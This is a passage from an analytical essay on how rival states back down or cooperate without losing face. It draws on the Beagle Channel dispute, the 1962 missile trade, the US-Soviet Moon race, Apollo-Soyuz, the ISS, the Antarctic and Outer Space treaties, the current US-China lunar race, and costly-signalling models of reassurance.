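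Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, asked 799 international affairs experts in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Taiwan and India, about a hypothetical crisis between their country and China. They gave their views twice, first at a stage when the two governments were still dealing with the crisis privately, and again after reading that Beijing had issued a public threat, led a wave of online outrage and allowed street demonstrations.

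The anger made China look more determined to the experts, who now thought it more likely to use force or economic punishment and less likely to back down. American experts had been the most confident that China would back down, and they, along with the British and Australians, changed their views more than experts in the other six countries. But the experts also became more willing to approve a military response and to stand firm against economic punishment, and this outweighed any increase in caution.

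Experts who spoke Chinese felt warmer towards China than other experts did, favoured tougher policies, and seemed less easily provoked by the publicity. An earlier survey of ordinary citizens in eleven countries, Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, also compared views before and after the outburst. The citizens saw much less resolve in Chinese public opinion than the experts did, but they also became more willing to escalate. This method has a weakness, because people who are asked twice can guess that the new information is meant to change their minds.

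Public anger sometimes strengthens a government's threats, as intended. *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* (Chubb, 2026) reconstructs the 2012 crisis over Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both China and the Philippines claim. It argues that online nationalism helped China deter the Philippines from resisting its seizure of the reef. In Chubb's account, the anger drew attention to China's threat, and Beijing's visible control over the anger showed Manila that the threat was conditional.

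Leaders can also back down while their rhetoric is angry. Tønnesson (2023), in *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, argues that over three decades China has tended to back down when it risked a major conflict, even amid heavy rhetoric. Foreigners may not distinguish much between democracies and dictatorships when judging what a leader risks by backing down. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, an experiment with 1,404 Americans, found that they expected leaders of both to suffer politically for it, although Fearon had expected democracies to have an advantage.

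### What courts and mediators have achieved

Historical records avoid the main weakness of the surveys because they cover terms that governments actually had to accept. In *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, Todd Allee and Paul Huth (2006) compared territorial disputes that governments took to arbitration or court with those they tried to settle in direct talks. Governments were more likely to choose a legal ruling when they could expect strong opposition at home to a negotiated concession. Kyle Beardsley and Nigel Lo extended the argument to mediation in *Third-Party Conflict Management and the Willingness to Make Concessions*, and found that third parties made it easier for states to concede.

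These patterns fit the idea that outside bodies give leaders political cover, but governments choose which disputes to send to them. A government that has already decided to settle may go to court for an excuse, and the court then changes only how the concession looks. The court still helps if the government would otherwise have backed out of settling.

Argentina's dispute with Chile over three islands in the Beagle Channel, which nearly led to war in December 1978, shows how much the outcome depends on the leader. Argentina agreed in 1971 to accept an arbitration ruling. The 1977 ruling gave the islands to Chile, and the junta declared it void. In 1980 the Pope's mediators proposed that Chile keep the islands but accept limits on its rights in the surrounding sea, and the junta did not accept that either. In 1984 the elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, held a referendum on a treaty that also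 left the islands with Chile. More than 80% of voters supported it, but the Senate then approved it by only one vote.

In the Beagle Channel dispute between Argentina and Chile, the 1977 arbitration ruling, the Pope's 1980 proposal and the 1984 treaty all gave the disputed islands to Chile. Argentina's junta could have used either the arbitration or the Pope's mediation as political cover for conceding them, but it used neither. President Alfonsín used the mediation and held a referendum for further cover. The mediation was only part of the reason he could settle, because the treaty's sea limits also made it better for Argentina than the original ruling, and defeat in the Falklands had discredited the officers who had wanted to fight.

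China's conduct in the South China Sea also suggests that a government may avoid a court even when its public would support using one. Asia Society's *Surveys Found Majority of Chinese Actually Supported South China Sea Arbitration* describes an April 2013 survey of more than 1,400 people in five large Chinese cities, in which 62% favoured submitting the disputes to UN arbitration and 23% were opposed. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found similar support in a larger online survey between October 2015 and March 2016. Beijing nevertheless refused to take part in the case the Philippines had brought, and rejected the tribunal's ruling in July 2016. Many respondents may have expected China to win, but Beijing did not try to use the political cover that their support seemed to offer.

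A concession that a mediator makes possible may also not last. In *Agreement without Peace?* (2008), Beardsley found that mediation helps states reach agreements in the short term but can leave them more likely to return to crisis later. A mediator can add money or pressure to make a deal attractive, but these fade once the mediator's attention moves elsewhere. The parties may also learn less about each other's strength than they would by bargaining alone. Political cover has the same limitation, because it helps a leader sign an agreement but does not solve the commitment problem.

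### The missile trade of 1962

A leader can also avoid audience costs by hiding the concession. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev publicly offered to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba if the United States removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months, but that Moscow could not present this as part of a deal. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. When the ambassador brought a letter setting out the arrangement, Robert Kennedy gave it back.

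The United States had removed its Jupiter missiles by the end of April 1963, and the administration denied that it had traded them. The Americans who rallied to President Kennedy after the crisis did not know that the missiles were part of the bargain.

Kennedy also had a plan to involve the UN, according to Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, who revealed it in 1987. If Khrushchev had refused the private offer, a former UN official named Andrew Cordier would have asked the UN secretary-general, U Thant, to propose the missile trade publicly. Kennedy could then have accepted the same terms as a UN proposal instead of a Soviet demand. He seems to have preferred secrecy to a public UN proposal.

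Secrecy protected Kennedy but not Khrushchev, who had retreated publicly and could not show anyone what he had got in return. His colleagues removed him in October 1964, and Cuba was among their complaints. A public proposal from U Thant would have hurt Kennedy more, but it would have given Khrushchev something to cite in his defense. The colleagues who removed Khrushchev were senior party officials, many of whom knew far more than the public did. Surveys of ordinary citizens, in China or anywhere else, can't show whether such officials would accept the UN's word as an excuse.

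Secret concessions suit a single act that the other side can check for itself, such as removing missiles from Turkey. They are much less suited to a long-term limit on a technology, because legislatures, companies and laboratories must know the rules to follow them.

### From islands to a technology race

Losing a technology race may not involve backing down. When a government promises to be first and comes second, voters who punish it are punishing a failure, not the abandonment of a threat. If state B's crew lands on Mars before state A's, neither a court nor a mediator can change that result or make state A's voters overlook it.

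An outside body can help when a government has a choice, such as whether to stop a programme or accept a cap. Hamaguchi faced such a choice in 1930. Suppose a trailing government has promised to match its rival's most advanced system and now wants to sign a limit that would keep it behind. Its leaders would find it easier to say at home that they are accepting a limit a UN panel has proposed for every country than that they are accepting it because they are losing. If the Japanese figures are any guide, the government should sign while the race is still open, because political cover that wins majority support before a loss may fall well short of it afterwards.

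Losing a technology race could provoke a milder or a stronger public reaction than losing an island. A lost race takes away no territory, so the reaction may be closer to the one in the drone study, where UN mediation brought majority support. But survey respondents could easily understand the loss of an island. They might not understand a limit on computing power at all, and officials and newspapers would then decide for them whether it was a surrender.

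There is also no obvious court to settle a technology race. Judges can rule on who owns a reef because states have agreed on some law about territory, but no law gives a country the right to lead in a technology. The nearest examples are rulings on trade in the materials a technology needs. In 2014 the World Trade Organization ruled against China's export limits on rare earths, metals that the electronics industry depends on, and China dropped its quotas the following year. Few people in China had strong feelings about the quotas, so the government had little need of an outside ruling to justify backing down. The organization's appeals court stopped functioning in December 2019, when it no longer had enough judges to hear appeals.

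The experiment closest to a technology race took place during the trade war between the United States and China. In *Win-Win Deescalation* (2024), Kai Quek and John Koo tested whether a government could describe its own retreat as a victory. Some descriptions persuaded Chinese respondents that China had won, and reduced the political damage to their government from de-escalating. But when the United States also claimed victory to its own public, the Chinese government's story could become less convincing, even if the United States had backed down.

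Boasting by the leading state can therefore undermine its rival's public justification for backing down, but the leading state can also provide one. *Untying Hands* (Quek, 2022) found that a government can make backing down less damaging for an opposing leader, for example by offering reassurance or appealing to a shared norm. An outside body might help by writing a single account of the agreement, which both governments would promise to repeat, but neither could then tell its own voters that it had won.

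## Joint projects and commons in space and Antarctica

If two rivals go to the Moon together, neither comes second, whereas no court or mediator can change who gets there first. President Kennedy offered the Soviet Union a joint expedition in September 1963, more than two years after he had committed the United States to landing on the Moon before the end of the decade. The joint expedition never took place, and the Soviet Union lost the race without a war.

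### A contest for standing

In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. That October the US government received confidential polls on which country Western Europeans thought was ahead in space. In Britain 78% said the Soviet Union and 7% the United States, and in France 80% and 2%. Kennedy had already asked his advisers to find something the United States could do first. They considered a laboratory in orbit and a flight around the Moon, but NASA, the American space agency, thought only a Moon landing gave a sure chance of winning. A landing was difficult enough to give American industry time to make up the Soviet lead in large rockets.

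The military stakes were low. NASA's administrator, James Webb, and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, advised in May 1961 that the United States trailed only in the spectacular flights that brought prestige, not in the scientific, commercial or military uses of space. A Moon rocket also needed far more powerful engines than a missile did. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told Webb that he was "not that interested in space" and could justify the cost only as a way to beat the Soviet Union. Apollo, the landing programme, took 2.2% of federal spending at its peak, and a joint landing would have removed most of Kennedy's reason for paying for it.

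### The offer of September 1963

Kennedy first raised the idea privately with Nikita Khrushchev at their Vienna summit in June 1961. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025), Khrushchev reportedly said no, then said "Why not?", then said disarmament had to come first. Apollo Explorer's online copy of *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of a later joint flight, quotes a 1962 letter in which Khrushchev suggested pooling the two countries' efforts. His correspondence with Kennedy led to three small projects, including one on weather satellites.

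In the summer of 1963 the British astronomer Bernard Lovell toured Soviet observatories and reported that Moscow seemed to have postponed a Moon landing. Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had told him that nobody knew how to protect a crew from solar outbursts, that launching enough equipment was too expensive, and that robots could do the science more cheaply. Some Americans saw an opportunity. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, saw a ploy to put the American programme under international scrutiny. When reporters asked Kennedy in July whether he would continue without a competitor, he said he would, because a flight to the Moon would demonstrate a capacity to dominate space.

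Two months later Kennedy asked the UN General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition". His aide Arthur Schlesinger, quoted in The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*, had put the proposal in a draft without knowing whether Kennedy would accept it. Schlesinger had forgotten about Vienna, and Kennedy's quick approval surprised him.

Alton Frye, an analyst at RAND, suggested soon afterwards that Kennedy was worried about a slipping schedule and a Congress unwilling to pay, and that he also wanted to extend the thaw that had produced that summer's nuclear test ban. The historian Giles Alston later pointed out that Kennedy probably would have consulted Congress beforehand if its support had been his main concern, but he did not. Better relations with Moscow are therefore the more likely motive. But Kennedy's advisers still wanted some credit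 for winning. McGeorge Bundy told him two days before the speech that if the two countries cooperated, the United States could argue that its crash effort had made the Soviets willing to do so.

### What Khrushchev thought of it

Smith (1963), in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*, reported that Soviet diplomats seemed delighted with the speech and that Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko called it "very good". But the Soviet government made no official comment, and its newspapers mostly ignored the proposal. Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev* reproduces a report of 26 October in which Khrushchev said his country had no present plans to fly people to the Moon and wished the Americans success. Within two weeks he insisted that he had not given up the lunar project.

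In *Memorandum for the President*, Bundy (1964) advised Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's successor, to see whether the Soviets carried out their existing agreements before taking another public step. At the end of April, NASA told Johnson that the Soviets had still not responded to the UN proposal.

Khrushchev's private intentions are uncertain because most of the evidence comes from his son Sergei, a rocket engineer, whose accounts varied. In 1997 Sergei told a reporter that his father had decided in early November 1963 to accept Kennedy's offer of a joint lunar mission. According to Sietzen's *Soviets Planned to Accept JFK's Joint Lunar Mission Offer* (1997), Khrushchev reasoned that the Americans would get hold of Soviet technology anyway, so the Soviet Union might as well learn from theirs. Kennedy's assassination later that month ended the plan. In a later account, which UAWire's *Khrushchev's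 son* takes from the news agency TASS, Sergei mentioned only that his father refused, for fear that the Americans would discover how weak the Soviet programme was.

These accounts are consistent if the refusal happened in 1961, as Sergei said it did in The World's *Khrushchev's son recalls Sputnik, Gagarin ascent in US-Soviet space race* (2019). He said his father feared in 1961 that joint work would reveal Soviet weakness and invite a first strike, but by 1963 thought the Soviet Union strong enough to destroy the United States and so safe enough to cooperate. In the same interview, however, Sergei said Kennedy repeated his offer after winning a second term. Kennedy never won a second term, so Sergei's memory needs checking against documents. The historian Asif Siddiqi told The Space Review that recently declassified files in a Moscow archive probably contain more about the subject.

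Khrushchev's later conduct does not suggest that he was very eager to share. After Kennedy's death he had no personal relationship with Johnson, and the Soviet missile forces firmly opposed cooperation. In July 1964 Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of Soviet rockets, told Khrushchev that a Moon landing would cost about $4 billion. On 3 August the government made a landing a national priority, more than three years after Kennedy started the race.

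### What the Americans were prepared to share

Congress and much of the American press disliked the offer. Aviation Week's *Kennedy's Offer Stirs Confusion, Dismay* reports that most observers took it to mean either that the United States could not land by 1970 or that it no longer wanted to pay. Khrushchev had worried that cooperation would reveal weakness, and these critics thought even proposing it did. Kennedy wrote to Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee on NASA's budget, that Apollo let the United States offer cooperation without seeming weak. The letter did not satisfy Congressman Olin Teague, who told his staff he would as soon cooperate with a rattlesnake.

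Thomas's subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget to $4.2 billion from the $5.7 billion the administration had requested. In December 1963 Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint manned landing with another country without congressional consent. It repeated the ban in later budgets, although Johnson called it "unnecessary and undesirable".

Ten days before his death, Kennedy had ordered NASA to develop proposals, and the agency reported to Johnson in January 1964. NASA ruled out any project that would make the United States depend on Soviet performance. It wanted the Soviets to meet their existing obligations first. The two sides would then exchange data from past flights, which the Americans could partly check against other sources, and afterwards describe their lunar programmes in outline. They would discuss detailed plans only after that. NASA thought the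 most realistic joint work was a set of unmanned flights to study radiation, micrometeoroids and possible landing sites.

Under these rules each country could still have landed alone, so the two could still have raced to land first. To end that race, they would have had to fly a mission that neither could complete without the other, and NASA refused to do this. The report also described a difficulty with more modest sharing. A country that was far ahead would have little interest in its rival's data on landing sites, but if the two were level, the data might decide the race and neither would want to give it away.

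NASA's *The Development of International Space Cooperation* attributes the failure of all these proposals to the Soviet Union's 1964 decision to proceed alone. By then, even if the Soviet government had been willing, the proposals would also have needed the consent of Congress.

### How the Soviet Union lost

The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, failed on all four of its flights between 1969 and 1972. One failure wrecked its launch pad 17 days before Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. From then until 1989, the Soviet government denied that it had been racing. In October 1969 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, described orbiting stations as the main road into space, and in April 1971 the Soviet Union launched Salyut 1, the first space station.

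Sergei Khrushchev remembered a muted Soviet reaction to the Moon landing. In Scientific American's *The Moon Landing through Soviet Eyes*, he says that *Pravda* covered it with a small front-page article and three columns on page five. Some of his colleagues felt insulted and others tried to ignore it, while ordinary people had more pressing problems. He worked for a design bureau that competed with Korolev's, which may have made the loss easier for him to accept.

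The defeat was bearable for several reasons. The landing did not weaken Soviet security, and by 1969 the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in long-range missiles. Unlike Kennedy, Soviet leaders had not staked their reputations at home on a date for a landing, and Khrushchev, who had approved the programme, had lost office in 1964. The denial was less useful abroad, because everyone could see who had landed. Space stations helped more there, because the Soviet Union really had launched the first one.

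Secrecy let Moscow deny that it was racing to the Moon, but it also made a joint landing harder, because Soviet engineers would have had to show the Americans the programme they were hiding. It is difficult for a government to prepare both to share a victory and to conceal a defeat. The Moon race may also be a weak test of whether shared arrangements prevent escalation, since the Soviet Union was unlikely to fight a nuclear-armed rival over prestige anyway.

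### A handshake after the race

Cooperation became much easier once the race was over. Apollo Explorer traces the change to letters between Keldysh and NASA's new administrator, Thomas Paine, in 1969 and 1970, after twelve years of failed efforts. In May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed to a joint flight at the same Moscow summit that produced the first limits on nuclear missiles. An American Apollo and a Soviet Soyuz docked in orbit on 17 July 1975.

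The United States was clearly ahead, having landed six crews on the Moon. *Apollo-Soyuz orbital partnership born* (2012) notes that both countries had by then launched space stations and that relations were improving. Each country paid for its own spacecraft. The flight cost the Americans about $250 million, even though they used an Apollo left over from the Moon programme. It gave them a close look at Soviet methods and a mission to fly before the Space Shuttle was ready.

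The Apollo-Soyuz flight let the Soviet Union appear publicly as the equal of the country that had beaten it to the Moon. Older docking systems had a probe on one ship and a socket on the other. For this flight, engineers built matching rings so that either ship could take the active part, and the crews docked twice to give each a turn. The matching design was partly practical, because the two governments wanted ships that could rescue each other's crews, but it also meant that neither country looked like the junior partner.

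Improved relations made the flight possible, but there is little sign that it helped them last. The two countries planned to dock a Space Shuttle with a Salyut station, but dropped the idea as relations worsened in the late 1970s. In 1982 President Reagan let their space agreement lapse because of martial law in Poland.

### Sharing a space station

Russia joined the International Space Station project in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Russia had a working station, Mir, and more experience of long flights than any other country, but very little money. The United States had money but no station, and its station project had just survived a vote in the House of Representatives by 216 to 215. In September, Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, agreed to combine the two countries' plans.

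The United States paid for much of Russia's entry into the International Space Station program. NASA gave Russia about $400 million for flights to Mir and related work, and it financed Zarya, the station's first module, which Russia built and the United States owns. Washington wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to hostile governments. Russia also agreed to observe international limits on missile exports and gave up a plan to transfer rocket engine technology to India.

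This time the Americans accepted the dependence that NASA had ruled out in 1964, and it brought delays and extra expense. The Russian living quarters, Zvezda, reached orbit in July 2000, about two years late, because Moscow had underfunded the work. NASA had meanwhile built a backup for some of the module's functions. After the last Shuttle flight in 2011, only the Soyuz could carry crews to the station, and NASA eventually paid about $90 million for a seat. Russia, which had joined as the poorer partner, controlled crew access until an American company began carrying crews in 2020.

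When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted work on the International Space Station. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister, suggested that the Americans use a trampoline to reach orbit and said Russia would not extend the partnership past 2020, but it did. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space agency, again threatened to end cooperation. President Putin dismissed him on 15 July, the day the two agencies announced they would fly each other's crew members. Russia later agreed to remain until 2028.

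The invasion ended other joint projects. The European Space Agency dropped Russia from its Mars rover mission, and Russian rockets stopped launching from French Guiana. Europe could replace those rockets, though with long delays. The station is harder to divide, because the Russian part provides much of the thrust that keeps it in orbit and the American part supplies most of the electricity.

The National Security Archive's *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space, Part 1* (2021) describes space as one of the few areas where collaboration survived the strains of the Cold War. The International Space Station has since survived worse strains, but mainly because neither side could leave easily. It kept engineers in daily contact during both crises but did not prevent either invasion. It also did not replace a race, because Russia had already lost the larger rivalry when it joined.

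### Claims that nobody had to give up

Sharing a commons requires less cooperation between rivals than a joint project does. Each state has to refrain from certain activities, but they don't have to build anything together or rely on each other's budgets. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, negotiated the Antarctic Treaty during a long crisis over Berlin and signed it in December 1959, without needing relations to improve first.

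Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952, Argentine sailors at Hope Bay fired over the heads of a British landing party. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised no claims but reserved the right to make their own.

Article IV of the treaty leaves these positions as they were. A country that signs does not renounce or weaken its claim, and signing does not oblige any other country to recognise it. While the treaty is in force, nothing a country does can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

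Suppose Argentina builds a hut in a bay that Britain also claims. Without the Antarctic Treaty, Britain would have to protest, and perhaps build a hut of its own, because silence might look like consent. Under the treaty, neither the hut nor Britain's silence affects either country's claim, so the hut serves only as a place to do science. Both governments can tell their voters that they have given up nothing.

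The treaty also bans military bases and weapons tests. Article VII lets observers from any country with a full vote at treaty meetings enter any station at any time. Inspection is easy because Antarctica has so few buildings and no local population, and a secret army there would be extremely hard to supply.

The 1982 Falklands War between Argentina and Britain tested these rules. In its last action, British forces removed an Argentine garrison from Southern Thule, an island about 60 kilometres north of the treaty area. Neither country fought inside the area, and both continued to take part in Antarctic meetings. This is a good result for the treaty, though neither country had much to gain by fighting further south.

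### The Moon as a commons

Space was simpler in one respect. No state had claimed any of it, so Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could bar national appropriation altogether, whether by claim of sovereignty, use or occupation. Two years later American astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, and Congress specified that such a flag was a gesture of national pride and not a claim. *Stairway to Heaven?*, a chapter on the landing, describes the tokens of world unity the astronauts also carried. The treaty did not reduce the prestige the United States gained from the landing, but it ensured that the Soviet Union lost no territory.

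The treaty is less clear about resources. It does not say whether a company that digs up lunar ice owns it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to settle this by declaring the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and committing its parties to create a system for sharing the benefits once mining was about to become feasible.

| | Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Moon Agreement (1979) |
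|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Suspends old claims and forbids new ones | Forbids claims to territory | Also treats resources as a common heritage |
| Inspection | Any station, at any time | Lunar bases, with notice and on a reciprocal basis | Lunar bases, with notice |
| Parties | Nearly 60 | More than 110 | 17 |
| United States, Russia and China | All three | All three | None |

Timing explains much of the difference. Suppose a resource is worth 100 to whichever state gets there first, and racing costs each state 10. If each has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 50 − 10 = 40, so both would prefer an equal share, worth 50. But a state will refuse an equal share once its chance of winning is above 60%. At 90%, racing is worth 80 to it. It might then accept a division of 85 to 15, which its rival would also prefer to racing, but that would make the ranking explicit in the agreement,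 as the naval ratio of 1922 did.

When states signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, no crew had landed on the Moon and nobody knew who would be first. By the time of the Moon Agreement in 1979, the United States had landed crews there six times, and American advocates of space settlement lobbied against the agreement, which might make their country share whatever it found. The Senate never voted on it. In Antarctica, too, states reached agreement early. They signed the Antarctic Treaty before anyone had found minerals worth extracting there, and banned mining in 1991 before anyone had begun.

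Neither of the successful treaties restricted what the rivals' armed forces most wanted, either. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not spy satellites, or missiles that pass through space on the way to a target. The Soviet Union was still testing a weapon that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circle, and the US government decided that this did not violate the treaty. If orbiting bombs had offered a large advantage, a rule with such a gap probably would not have held, and Article II might not have survived the resulting dispute.

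### Two lunar programmes

The United States and China are preparing separate Moon landings. Three Americans and a Canadian flew around the Moon in April 2026 on NASA's Artemis II mission, and the agency plans a landing in 2028. China intends to land two astronauts before 2030, after a test of its new capsule in 2027, an uncrewed landing in 2028 and a rehearsal in lunar orbit in 2029. The Americans still have to show that they can refuel a lander in space. Nautilus' *The U.S.-China Moon Race Has Reached a Critical Stage* (2026) finds no clear sign that either country is ahead.

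Prestige is again a large part of what is at stake. Clayton Swope, an analyst in Washington, says in NDTV's *NASA Artemis-II Success Sharpens Focus On China's 2030 Crewed Landing Goal* that there is "no bigger prize for China" than landing people on the Moon. DT Next's *Celestial rivalry* reports that American lawmakers worry that their country's prestige would suffer if China landed first. But the United States already made the first landing, in 1969, and cannot lose that achievement. The new contest also has a less definite end. Kang Guohua, a professor in Nanjing, told China's *Global Times* that the question is now who can stay longer and do more.

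That makes ownership matter more than it did for Apollo. Both countries are interested in the lunar south pole, where ice may lie in craters close to ridges with almost constant sunlight. There are few such places. Article II prohibits either country from claiming one, but a base with a wide safety zone could keep others out without a claim.

The United States and China have each gathered partners around their own plans. More than 60 states have signed the American-led Artemis Accords, which treat mining as compatible with the Outer Space Treaty. China and Russia lead a separate project for a research station. Because the two groups are rivals, neither makes coming second easier to accept for the country leading the other.

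American law makes a joint project with China unlikely. Since 2011 a clause in NASA's budget, the Wolf Amendment, has barred the agency from working bilaterally with China unless Congress authorises the work or NASA certifies that it carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology. The 1963 clause was similar but covered only a manned landing. China's separate programme predates the amendment, since Beijing approved plans for its own space station in 1992. But the amendment slows even small exchanges. After China brought back rocks from the Moon in 2020, NASA-funded researchers waited until late 2023 for clearance to apply for samples.

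The amendment does not cover talks among many countries. A UN working group that includes the United States and China is due in 2027 to propose principles for using space resources, a year before the first of the planned landings. Neither country has yet built anything at the moon's south pole that it would have to share under such principles.

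## How a rival shows that an offer to cooperate is sincere

A government that receives an offer to cooperate has to guess why its rival made it. If the rival is ahead, the offer may be a trick to freeze the race while it leads. In July 1963, for example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. China, which had not yet tested a bomb, called the treaty a fraud meant to preserve the three powers' monopoly. If the rival is behind, its offer may look like a sign of weakness, which tempts the leading state to press harder, or like a way to buy time.

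Mistaking a greedy rival for a frightened one, or the reverse, is harmful because the two call for different treatment. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) explains that the usual advice is to deter a greedy state through strength and resolve. A state that is arming out of fear may respond to the same measures by arming more. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe, even if neither wants to attack. The way out is reassurance, in which a state shows that its intentions are peaceful by doing something a hostile state would be less willing to do.

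### What a gesture is worth

Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that reassurance works if trustworthy states will take bigger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones will.

Suppose joining a partnership with a sincere rival is worth 10 to a state, joining with an insincere rival who exploits it is worth 0, and continuing to race is worth 6. The state should join only if it thinks the chance that its rival is sincere is above 0.6. It initially puts that chance at 0.4, so joining has an expected value of only 4 and it keeps racing.

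Now suppose the rival can make a costly gesture, such as dismantling some of its best equipment. Sincere rivals do this with probability 0.9 and insincere ones with probability 0.2. The chance that the rival is sincere and makes the gesture is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the chance that it is insincere and makes it anyway is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. A state that sees the gesture should therefore raise its estimate to:

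0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

| What the rival does | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | New estimate that it is sincere | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the costly gesture | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| Makes no costly gesture | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Gives a friendly speech | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 4.0 |

The speech is not evidence of sincerity, because sincere and insincere rivals would both give it. The costly gesture is persuasive because a sincere rival is 4.5 times as likely as an insincere one to make it. Even so, it would not persuade a state that initially put the probability of sincerity below 0.25, and a state that does join still runs a one in four risk of exploitation. Sincerity also doesn't solve the commitment problem, since a government that means its promise today may want something different once it is stronger.

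### Starting small

To show that it is sincere, a state has to make a gesture that an insincere state would find too costly to make, but that a sincere state would risk even if it were frightened. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that such gestures exist. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, call the difficulty of finding one the Goldilocks problem and test Kydd's answer to it, which is to start with a small gesture.

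In Kydd's model, two states choose whether to cooperate on a minor matter and then on a major one. In the version that Yoder and Haynes use, a sincere state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits its partner, while an insincere state gets 1 and 2 respectively. Either kind loses 1 if its partner exploits it and gets 0 if neither cooperates. The minor matter has the same payoffs on a smaller scale. A state's choice on the minor matter reveals whether it is sincere only if an insincere state would rather cheat then than wait to cheat on the major one, while a sincere state is still willing to risk being exploited.

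These payoffs imply the following limits on the size of the first step:

| Initial estimate that the other side is sincere | Smallest useful first step, as a share of the major matter | Largest first step a sincere state would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40% | 67% |
| 0.10 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 11% |

Kydd concludes that sincere states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. That is true here, but the range of suitable steps shrinks very quickly as trust falls. Two governments that start with a trust level of 0.05 would have to judge the stakes almost perfectly, and they may not agree on what the stakes are.

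When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, sincere players identified each other best at intermediate stakes, as the model predicts, but they cooperated much less often than predicted. Even the most informative gestures left players quite unsure of each other, and low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder. The players could also see the exact payoffs, which governments never can.

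A state may also have a reason to join before it is convinced that its rival is sincere. *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* (2025) adds the possibility that cooperation changes what the rival wants. A sincere state may then risk cooperating first, and may even continue after a bad response, in the hope of winning its rival over. In the first example, joining at an estimate of 0.4 becomes worthwhile if doing so has more than a one in three chance of making an insincere rival sincere. American engagement with China after the Cold War rested partly on this hope, and many in Washington now think the engagement failed.

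### Four ways to pay

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts costly signals by when a state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the state does later. He tested them on 1,707 American adults, who read that one country had threatened war over territory. He randomly varied the type of cost and its size (0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale), then asked how likely the country was to carry out its threat. The experiment covered only threats, so the examples of reassurance below are illustrations.

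| Type of cost | When the state pays | How it might be used for reassurance | Average belief in the threat at no, low and high cost (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Writing off a poor country's debts | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Promising its own public that it will not attack | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Paying a yearly share of a joint laboratory | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
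| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its word | Leaving a deposit with an outside body | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

Of the four types of cost, only a recoverable one made the threat more believable when it was small. Even a high installment cost was not significantly better than none, perhaps because people discounted future payments. A state that hopes to reassure its rival with a small sacrifice should probably consider a recoverable deposit first.

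Accepting a large loss shows that a state cares about the dispute, which helps make its threats credible, but it does not show that the state is peaceful. An insincere state that expects a large gain from cheating may be just as willing to accept the loss. To reassure a rival, a state has to accept a penalty that would fall mainly on states that intend to cheat. A deposit does this, since a state that keeps the agreement gets it back, and so does a promise that is embarrassing to break.

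This makes sunk costs the least suitable type. They may also be rare, since *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024), by Quek and Dan Altman, found almost no clear cases in the scholarly literature of states spending money solely to show resolve. States prefer to spend on things that would help them fight. Bomb shelters, for example, make a threat more believable because they would reduce a state's losses in a later war, and they alarm a rival for the same reason. Carl Spaatz, a former chief of the US Air Force, thought Soviet shelter building could be one of the most significant signs of Moscow's intentions.

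Tying hands, or making a promise that leaders would be penalized for breaking, suits reassurance better. In Quek's earlier article *Type II Audience Costs* (2017), the penalty for entering a conflict after promising to stay out has two parts. Leaders lose support for being inconsistent, and they lose the extra approval that staying out had earned them. Joining an international body can work in a similar way. Martin's *International Institutions* (2010) describes how such bodies might influence states by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals.

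The right gesture also depends on who is ahead. A leading state has to give up something that would help it exploit its lead, such as exclusive control of key equipment. A trailing state has to show that it isn't stalling, so its gesture should slow its own effort to catch up. An equal pause by both sides is a weak signal from either one, because it leaves the leader ahead and gives the trailing state time to prepare.

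### Kennedy's summer of 1963

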